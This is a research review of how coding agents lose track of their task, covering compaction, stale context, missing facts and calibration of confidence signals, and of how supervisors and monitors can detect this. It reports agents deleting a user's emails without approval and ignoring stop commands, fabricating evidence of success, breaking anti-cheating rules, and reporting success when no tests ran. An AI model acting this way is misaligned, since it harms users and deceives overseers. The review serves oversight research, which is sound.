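# Making an agent's loss of task understanding visible to its human supervisors

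## Agents, supervisors and the signals between them

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Its supervisor is the person who assigned the task, or who oversees the agent and can stop or correct it. To do the task, the agent needs to understand what the user wants, what the code does, and even which directory it is in. That understanding can be wrong from the start or go wrong later, and the agent will often keep editing and testing anyway. The text on the supervisor's screen may then look much as it would in a run that is going well. Researchers study how the supervisor could find out in time to intervene.

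### A supervised session

Anthropic's documentation page *Explore the context window* simulates a session with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A programmer asks the agent to fix a bug that gives users an authorisation error after the system renews their login. The request takes up 45 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). By then the software has given the model about 7,850 tokens of standing instructions, project conventions and notes from earlier sessions, none of which appears in the terminal.

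From here on the session is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's agent Codex. The model produces either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, for example to read a file. If it requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user and the turn ends.

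That surrounding software is the harness. It runs the tools and manages the text the model receives. It also controls how much of that text the person sees, and in the simulated session the two amounts are very different:

| Step | What the model receives or writes | What the terminal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 7,850 tokens of instructions and notes | Nothing |
| Reading four source files | 6,900 tokens of code | One line per file |
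| Explaining the bug | 800 tokens | The full text |
| Editing two files | 1,000 tokens | The changed lines in full |
| Running the tests | 1,200 tokens of output | A notice and the number of tests passed |
| Closing message | 400 tokens | The full text |

So the programmer reads the agent's conclusions in full but sees only a line or two about the material they are based on. If the agent had misread one of the four files, its closing message (bug fixed, test added, all tests pass) could have been identical.

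The programmer may not be approving individual steps either. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, recent versions start by default in a mode where a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the programmer. A programmer who notices something wrong can still press Escape to cancel the running tool call, or type a correction, which the agent reads once its current tool calls finish.

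The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including both what it reads and what it writes. For several current Claude models it is a million tokens, by Anthropic's figures, but long sessions still fill it. The harness then performs compaction, replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary so that work can continue. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests, important code snippets, errors and pending tasks. It drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may also be lost. The programmer sees a one-line notice that compaction has happened. In Codex, Bolin explains, the compacted record includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation, so users cannot simply read that item to check what has survived.

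The trajectory is the full record of a run: the agent's messages, its actions and the results it received. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as $\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is the resulting observation. A prefix is the part that exists at a given moment, up to $a_t$ and $o_t$. A live warning system has only the prefix, while a researcher who studies a failed run afterwards has the whole trajectory and knows how it ended. Claude Code saves each message and tool result to a file as it works, so the record on disk can contain things that compaction has removed from the model's context.

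A self-report is anything the agent says about its own knowledge, confidence or errors. Activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether the code is currently correct. Probes may add information that the model's output doesn't provide. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small probes could distinguish questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer, which the model's output probabilities alone did not reveal. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a user of a commercial agent normally lacks.

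### Three ways to have the wrong picture

An agent has lost task understanding when what it takes to be true of the task or codebase is wrong or missing in a way that affects its next actions. "Takes to be true" means only that its actions and messages rely on it. The agent has no direct view of the project. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's environment into a log of past interactions, which the agent can read completely, and the state of the outside system, which it can observe only in part, through tool calls. Problems with either part can lead to a loss of understanding.

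Sometimes an agent never correctly understands its situation. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into the project's repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. No error appeared until step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the agent was not in a repository.

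An agent can also understand its task correctly at first and then lose that understanding. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and in Yue's words the agent "lost my original instruction". It then began deleting emails. Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the whole inbox was deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. The explanation for the agent's behavior comes from Yue, who left part of it open. She had earlier removed every instruction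 to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

In the remaining case the picture was right when the agent formed it, and then the world changed. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, had an agent maintain a small online shop. The agent read a configuration file that set the threshold for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowered it to 50, outside the agent's view. Asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent answered no. The paper gives an exact definition for this. An observation $o_i$ of a resource $R$ is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the agent's context $C^j$ but a fresh reading would give something else:

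$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \ \text{and}\ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file the agent has read changes on disk. Such a note probably has limited benefit. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 40 questions whose evidence changed right after the agent read it. The model got 20 right with no warning and 26 with an alert that the file had been modified. When the harness repaired or removed the outdated text, the model got all 40 right.

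Some definitions of error would miss the shop agent's failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. The shop agent had no sign of the edit, so by that standard it made no error, even though its understanding had failed and a supervisor would want to know.

Loss of task understanding differs from lack of skill, where the agent has the right information but does not know how to do the work. Zhao and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the information needed to avoid the mistake was already available, and they attribute more failures to misused information than to missing ability. Annotators made these judgements by reading transcripts. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar distinction by experiment. The researchers ran an agent partway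 through a programming task, saved its history and workspace, and continued twice from that point, once undisturbed and once with a change to something that mattered, such as the code, a tool or a requirement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones, and all 17 systems tested did worse after a change. An agent that can finish the original task from a given point but fails from the same point after a change probably did not fail for lack of basic programming ability. However, the drop does not measure outdated understanding alone, because the changed continuations could also require the agent to preserve a colleague's edits or recover from a broken process, and some agents may be bad at that.

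In deliberate deception, the agent understands the state of the task but misreports it, whereas an agent that has lost understanding accurately reports a false belief. Either can tell the supervisor that the work is done when it is not. Loss of understanding can also be followed by deception. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of their failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run had become unrecoverable. The original mistake in these runs was usually not a lie, but a mistake such as a wrong directory does not explain the false final report. The transcript alone will rarely show what, if anything, the agent intended by that report.

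### What a useful warning requires

For a warning to do any good, four things have to be true:

1. Evidence of the problem exists somewhere.
2. Something extracts that evidence.
3. The result reaches the supervisor in time.
4. The supervisor acts well on it.

The benefit disappears if any one condition fails. If each of the four conditions held 80% of the time, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold in $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of cases.

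Where a supervisor can find evidence of lost understanding depends on how the agent lost it. In the website run, a single command to print the current directory would have exposed the mistake. In the shop, the new threshold was in the file but not in the agent's context. No probe of the model's activations could have revealed that the shop's threshold was now 50, because the model had never received that information. In the inbox case, the best evidence was probably Yue's own knowledge of what she had told the agent.

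Extraction is hard even when the evidence is in plain text. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, prefixes of 600 runs and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no recovery. Its positive answers were correct 82% of the time, but it identified only 18% of the cases when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. A monitor has trouble detecting that an agent has lost track of the user's request when the monitor doesn't have that request itself.

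Timing makes this worse. In the same failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median gap between that error and the point of no recovery was one step. The first visible sign came at around step 16. The monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before recovery became impossible. Human supervisors may be able to rescue more runs than these numbers suggest, because the annotators counted a run as unrecoverable if they saw no later recovery by the agent on its own. A person who looked in at step 15 of the website run could have rescued it by naming the right directory. The short window is more realistic for actions like deleting email.

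People who have come to rely on an automated system tend to check it too little, which researchers call automation complacency. Even a supervisor who notices a problem can act well only if the controls work. Yue did notice, and according to the AI Incident Database she repeatedly told the agent to stop while it carried on.

### Measuring whether a signal is any good

Many of the signals a supervisor might receive are numbers, such as an agent's stated confidence that it will succeed or a monitor's estimate of the risk that it won't. Such numbers can be good in two separate ways.

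The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose an agent says it is 90% confident on each of ten tasks and solves six. Its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a mixture of confidence levels. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of predictions $n_b$ in it:

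$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of tasks in the bin that the agent solved, and conf is its average stated confidence. If the same agent reports 50% confidence on ten further tasks and solves five, the ECE over all twenty is $\tfrac{10}{20}(0.3) + \tfrac{10}{20}(0) = 0.15$. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method ranks first.

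The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. For the ten tasks where the agent reported 90% confidence, each of the six successes contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each of the four failures $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for an average score of 0.33. The agent would have scored better, at 0.25, by reporting 50% every time.

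The other way a number can be good is by ranking runs in the right order. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the equivalent for confidence as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins.

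AUROC is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the monitor gives the failed run the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. Suppose a monitor gives two failed runs scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three successful runs scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure at 0.7 scores higher than all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Oh and colleagues tested the stated confidence of two models on simulated customer-service tasks and found AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69.

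Calibration and ranking can come apart completely. Take ten tasks, six solved and four failed, and four agents that state their confidence differently (the ECE here uses bins ten percentage points wide):

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99% on the solved tasks, 95% on the failed ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
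| 90% on the solved tasks, 10% on the failed ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The agent that always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its supervisor choose which task to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, reports all three measures for this reason. The agent that reports 99% or 95% orders its tasks perfectly, but anyone who believed those numbers would expect nearly all of the failed tasks to be fine. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that AUROC misses this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same problem in several real model families, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but still had a high ECE.

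The Brier score penalizes both faults. For the agent that always says 90%, the score is the sum of 0.09 for miscalibration (the 30-point gap, squared) and 0.24 from the mix of successes and failures. Correcting the bias removes the 0.09, but the agent can reduce the 0.24 only by distinguishing tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail.

Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the supervisor uses the estimate. A supervisor with time to inspect the riskiest tenth of runs needs a good ranking and can ignore the exact values, but one who reads "90%" and decides from it whether to check the work needs calibrated estimates. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking, because developers can compare past estimates with past results and rescale. Rescaling can't produce a ranking if the predictor gives every run the same estimate. A high AUROC can also overstate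 how good a predictor is. If some tasks are much harder than others, a predictor can score well just by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. Some studies therefore use a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model.

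## How an agent's picture of its task goes wrong

Coding agents seem to fail more often because they misuse information they have than because they lack the skill for the job. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gathered Terminal-Bench runs of seven models in three harnesses and kept the 89 tasks with runs from all 21 model-harness combinations. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two human annotators then read the run and settled every label. The models date from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no combination passed more than 45% of the tasks. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the mix of causes may have shifted.

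In each failed run the annotators looked for the decisive error, meaning the one that determined the outcome in hindsight, and labelled its cause:

| Group | Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | Acted on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
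| | Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acted before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacked knowledge of the domain or tool | 24.0% |
| | Chose a reasonable strategy but executed it badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Ran into an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

An error is epistemic here if the information needed to avoid it was already available. These errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations, ranging from 44% to 80% of errors.

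In one run with a false premise, the task was to set up a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. The agent tried to create it with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This means only that `sudo` isn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Next it ran a line to create the folder without `sudo` and then add a user group with `sudo`. The same message came back. The shell runs the second command in such a line only if the first succeeds, so the folder already existed. But the agent took the message as another refusal and built a substitute folder in its home directory. At the end it checked the substitute's access rules, which were all correct.

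This run could just as well count as a misread message, so the 4.4% for misreading is probably low. The annotators agreed well on causes (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the boundaries between neighboring categories are partly a matter of convention.

### From the error to the first visible sign

The annotators also marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, the lock-in (the point after which the agent never got back on track) and the first visible sign of trouble. In the run where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory, these came at steps 2, 6 and 23.

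At step 2 the agent ran a one-line command to find the project's Git folder and move to the directory containing it with `cd`. If such a search finds nothing, the line gives `cd` the current directory, so the agent stays where it is and sees no error. That is probably what happened, though Zhao and colleagues record only that the move failed silently. A successful `cd` prints nothing either, so the agent couldn't tell from the empty output whether the move had worked. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch, again saw no output, and started work on the site.

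Across all the failed runs, which have a median length of 27 steps, the median lock-in comes at around step 12. Since the median decisive error comes at step 7, one would expect a typical run to stay recoverable for about five steps after it, but the median gap is only one step. The difference between two medians doesn't have to equal the median difference, as three invented runs show:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Gap |
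|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The real data are skewed in the same way. In 39% of failed runs, the error and the lock-in fell on the same step, while 239 runs (20%) stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. These slow failures make the median lock-in later but barely affect the median gap. A supervisor who needs three steps to react could still save at most 44% of the runs.

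Catching locked-in runs while they are still in progress is harder. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested caught at most 29% of them, and only when it was given the task's main requirements. The requirements helped most with errors that nobody can recognize without them. The share of runs caught rose from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises. For external obstacles it rose only from 38% to 42%, because the agent's behavior already shows that something has blocked it. The monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading prefixes of the runs. A stronger model might do better, and there are other ways to predict failure during a run.

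An alarm at every mistake would not help much either, since the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one such signal in 92% of the successful runs and in only 37% of the failed ones before lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on acting on the signals. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because many failed runs lock in before any signal appears, while in a successful run, which never locks in, the agent has until the end to respond.

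Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. In 24%, the agent mostly fixed the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps, and in 28% it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result. Both may look like diligent work to a supervisor. Agents that fabricated evidence of success typically began doing so at the lock-in step. The first visible sign of failure tends to come later, so a supervisor may read about an invented success before seeing any real error message.

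### Facts missing from the context

In the runs with `cd` and `sudo`, one more command would have settled the question. Sometimes the fact an agent needs isn't in the project at all. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, studied this by removing facts on purpose. They start from the idea that an edit is correct only if it agrees with facts elsewhere in the project, such as a renamed function or a configuration value. The agent can get such a fact from its context or from what the model memorized in training. For an edit $e_i$ made at time $t_i$, the number of missing facts is

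$$D(e_i) = \left| C^{(i)} \setminus (R_{t_i} \cup K_M) \right|$$

where $C^{(i)}$ is the set of facts the edit requires, $R_{t_i}$ the facts in the context at that moment and $K_M$ the facts the model $M$ has memorized. They call this number coherence debt.

To test whether missing facts cause an agent's failures, the researchers built projects with eight independent groups of files. The files in each group had to agree on a random value stored in one of them, and each group had four tests. With all eight values present, the agent passed all 32 tests. When the researchers removed the values for two, four, six or eight groups, the median run passed 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests, respectively. So each missing value made the agent fail only the tests that depended on it.

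What matters to a supervisor is how the agents behaved when the values were gone. They usually carried on, by guessing a value, leaving a placeholder or even creating the missing file themselves. Some reported that they were blocked, but this varied enormously. With all eight values missing, the counts were:

| Agent | Runs in which it reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus in Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
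| Claude Fable in Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet in Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2 in OpenCode | 0 of 6 |

The samples are small, and the last two rows differ in harness as well as model. But the four Claude models shared a harness and still ranged from one report in eight to eight in eight, so much of the variation must come from the model. If an agent never reports missing information, a supervisor can learn little from the absence of a report.

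Memorized facts also cause trouble when the project no longer matches what the model learned. Mohammadi and colleagues took a task that involved updating code for Pydantic, a widely used Python library, and renamed everything in the library. Without access to the files, seven models failed in the same way, with 66 of 70 runs passing exactly the same 24 of 79 tests. In a related experiment, they changed only some of the names. Agents used 30% of the changed names correctly when there were five and 18% when there were nineteen. For 39% of the nineteen names, the agent used the old and new versions side by side.

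Tracking which files an agent has read may not reveal which facts it is missing. The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects, by scoring how many of the files connected to an edit the agent had recently opened. The score predicted success no better than chance (AUROC about 0.49). The models may have already known these popular projects and so had less need to read the files. An agent that invents a missing file also produces more activity, so its log doesn't look emptier. Finding the missing facts would require checking what the agent produces or asking what it believes, for instance by having it write out a map of the codebase.

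### Outdated instruction files

Many projects keep instructions for agents in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. These files go out of date like any other documentation. Treude and Baltes scanned 356 repositories and flagged possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of them.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to an outdated line in an instruction file. The researchers found three real examples in active projects: a test command, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. Each had been correct until somebody moved the files it referred to. The researchers planted 22 bugs in these projects and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them. Across 732 runs, they left the outdated line in place, corrected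 it or removed it, and kept everything else the same.

When the instruction file contained the outdated line, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs for the test command, 55 of 80 for the procedure and none of 84 for the code location. No task in the last group needed the file that the line named, so the line's effect depended on whether the task required the agent to use it. Agents cited the instruction file before using an old path in only two of the 133 runs where they used one.

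The test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so the testing program found no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had piped its output through a second program to shorten it, and the shell reported only that the second program had succeeded. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call to the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected line. A supervisor who sees only that a test command was reported as successful could easily take the fix as verified when no test had run.

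The agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs, usually within a few calls, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run whichever version of the line they had. The immediate harm was therefore small. Sonnet made about two extra tool calls per run on the test command, and there was no detectable difference elsewhere. However, the agent mentioned the outdated path in its final message in only 21 of the 133 runs, and in those messages it never recommended correcting the file. No agent in any of the 732 runs edited the file, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

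An agent that follows an outdated path soon gets an error or an empty result. An outdated coding convention produces no such signal, and it did more damage. Mohammadi and colleagues built projects whose written standard contradicted the existing code, and agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice. In a larger comparison, agents wrote the better form in 100% of scored decisions when the standard was correct, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard was outdated. Agents without a standard reached 33% by following the existing code.

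Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from this that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds less well for commands and paths. Sonnet needed as many calls without any test command as with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In 20 of the 80 runs where the instructions no longer gave the procedure's path, agents guessed the old folder anyway. Only correcting the line kept every agent from using the old path.

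### What compaction removes

Summer Yue blamed compaction when her OpenClaw agent started deleting her email. Citing Yue's post, Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox and that Yue had to run to her computer to stop the agent. Her explanation is plausible, but it is only her own diagnosis of a single incident.

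An experiment modelled on the incident supports her. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the user's constraint in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped the constraint (37%).

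Repeating the constraint right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions suggest that a summary can do harm in ways other than leaving something out. In one session, the summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, which the user had never asked for.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after compaction, the harness sends the model only the compacted text, so discarded information doesn't reach the model again in that session. The agent can still reread a source file from disk, but an instruction that the user typed into the conversation is hard to recover because it often exists nowhere else. Harnesses also time compaction without regard to what the agent is doing. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), they usually compact either when the context is nearly full or at fixed intervals.

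Estimates of how much gets lost vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% on average. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in bug reports. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code and found that the first summary after an instruction kept 81% of 269 user constraints. Wang and colleagues tested mostly small open-weight models, and much of their material was separate conversations stitched together, which probably made a stray constraint easier to drop. The 81% figure is likely the better estimate for users of commercial coding agents.

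But the 81% is an average over very different kinds of instruction. The summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. That would explain the difference, because an agent can finish a feature without remembering that it was supposed to ask first.

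Losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents programs to rebuild from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. The model was explicitly asked to keep such constraints in its summaries. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a rule that is dropped once cannot return. The number of omitted rules varied widely by model, averaging 0.51 per summary for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

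Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether the harness compacted their context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, even though GPT-5.4 went through more than a dozen compactions per run at the lower setting. The goal and the half-finished program survive compaction, so a supervisor who judges the agent by its progress has no reason to suspect that it has lost a rule. The cheating in this experiment began before the first compaction, so the results don't show that agents broke rules because they had lost them. The evidence for that comes from the inbox experiment.

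Harness developers can probably prevent much of this. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, write down any lasting constraint and attach the list to every summary. The list preserved more than 90% of the constraints, and compliance in a multiple-choice test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. A user could also read such a list, though the researchers didn't test whether that helps.

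### Long contexts without compaction

A larger context window postpones compaction, but models may use its contents less well. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models' performance declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, falling by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled. Beyond that, results differed sharply between models, and some models' performance collapsed. A warning to supervisors based on input length would therefore need a different threshold for each model.

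Agents can do worse than these tests suggest, because they have to keep track of a goal as well as find facts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded in 40–50% of short tasks. When the same task was part of a longer history, fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded, although the relevant information was still in the context. The agents mostly lost track of their objective and got stuck in loops.

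More recent results for coding agents are milder. Mohammadi and colleagues stated sixteen rules once and then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks in sequence. In seven trials of about 140,000 tokens each, the agent kept every rule without rereading them. In another test, they put up to 128,000 characters (perhaps 30,000 tokens) between a fact and the edit that needed it, and the success rate didn't change with distance. These tasks were easy enough that agents got nearly everything right, which could hide a small decline. An explicit rule is also easier to keep than a goal that the agent must piece together from many messages.

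*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of steps. Keeping the context short made results worse rather than better, so the paper attributes the decline to the number of steps. But shortening the context may also have removed facts the agents still needed, which would fit Mohammadi and colleagues' findings on missing facts. For recent models at moderate context lengths, a fact that has dropped out of the context seems more dangerous than one far back in it.

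### Correct work that the agent overwrites

An agent can also be wrong about its own work. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs with the reference patch for each task, the fix that the project's developers adopted. The models were versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3, again from 2025. In two of the three harnesses, the five more capable models edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failed runs but still produced a wrong patch.

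The researchers sorted 914 such failures from one harness, SWE-Agent, by the pattern of edits. They classed 39.7% as coherence collapse, in which the agent "reaches correct code and then overwrites or thrashes it". This figure combines two patterns, and the evidence is stronger for the second. In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final patch. The count doesn't show whether any of the edits was correct, so some of these agents may have just tried several wrong fixes. In the other 97 runs, the agent made an edit that shared more than half of its tokens with the reference patch, then overwrote or damaged it. Five of these edits were identical to the reference, and another 25 came close.

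The agents in those five runs had solved the task and then undone the solution, presumably because they did not know it was right. Long contexts don't seem to explain this, because agents lost nearly correct patches about as often in short runs as in long ones (the correlation with length was 0.001). Repeated editing without a surviving result, however, became much more common as runs got longer.

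Kim and colleagues resubmitted the five identical edits, and all five passed the full set of tests. They propose that a harness save any edit that passes the project's existing tests, so that the agent can't lose it later. A supervisor could then compare the saved version with the final one. However, the researchers found the five edits by comparing them with the known answer. In live use, the harness would have to judge edits by the existing tests alone, which a wrong fix can also pass.

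## Asking an agent what it believes

Agents often don't mention that their understanding of a task is incomplete, so a supervisor may have to ask how the files fit together, what the agent has assumed, or whether it broke any instructions. When the question is about the code, researchers can check the answer against the code.

### A map every three actions

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) makes this comparison using small, computer-generated Python projects. Each project has 27 to 30 files, which pass data through a series of processing stages. Because a program writes the projects, the benchmark has a complete list of the links between files, from 70 to 84 per project. About two-thirds are import statements, which anyone who opens the file can see. Others are harder to find. For example, one file loads the stages named in a separate configuration file, so no import statement connects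 it to them.

A test goes as follows:

1. The agent starts without having seen the code and gets a budget of 20 actions. It can spend an action on opening a file, on searching for a term (which returns only file names and line numbers) or on reading the short description of one function.
2. After every three actions, the harness interrupts and asks for a map of the project in a fixed format. The map lists the files, their purposes, the links between them, the rules the project seems to follow and the parts that the agent hasn't explored. Writing it uses up no actions.
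3. The agent carries on exploring, normally with its earlier maps still in its context.
4. A program compares each map with the true list of links.

A link counts as correct only if the agent gives the right starting file, the right target file and the right type of link. Precision, $P$, is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of true links that the agent reported. The F1 score combines them:

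$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a project has 70 links and the agent reports 40, of which 35 are correct. Precision is 0.875, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.64. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so an agent can't score well by reporting only a few obvious links or by listing every possible link.

Of the six models that Sapunov tested, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest with 0.676, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.664. 98% of the links Claude reported were correct, but it found only half of the true links. Codex found 60% of them and made more mistakes. The other four, all Gemini models, scored between 0.15 and 0.47, which was worse than the 0.538 scored by a simple script that opened files at random and copied out their import statements. Newer models would probably do better.

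How a map changes during a run is also informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced its best map after nine actions, then omitted 12 correct links from a single later map. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model of the same generation, never dropped a correct link. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five parts of the project it had looked at most recently.

Sapunov's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss as a collapse of belief may be too strong. The earlier map was still in the model's context when it wrote the map without those 12 links. Sapunov suggests that the model may write each map from scratch instead of updating the last one. If so, the agent might still have used the missing links correctly in its work, and only the report got worse.

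Other results also suggest that a poor map can come from poor reporting. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented only two of the 40 incorrect links it reported. Nearly half came from confusion over the type of link, because the instructions didn't explain what to report when one file both imports another and calls a function in it. Every model scored zero on the project's rules until Sapunov explained the fields and added examples. Claude then scored 0.778. One rewording of the request raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for links by 0.141 and Claude's by only 0.012.

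An agent can also draw a poor map because it opened the wrong files. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.696 when it was given the whole project, much higher than when it explored for itself. Codex scored lower with the whole project, at 0.457, than when it explored. A supervisor can't tell from a poor map alone whether the agent looked in the wrong places, misunderstood what it read or reported it badly.

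A real project has no complete list of links to score against. However, ordinary software can check the import statements, and comparing one map with the next requires no list. If a link disappears from the map while the code stays the same, the supervisor has a reason to ask about it.

### How asking changes the agent

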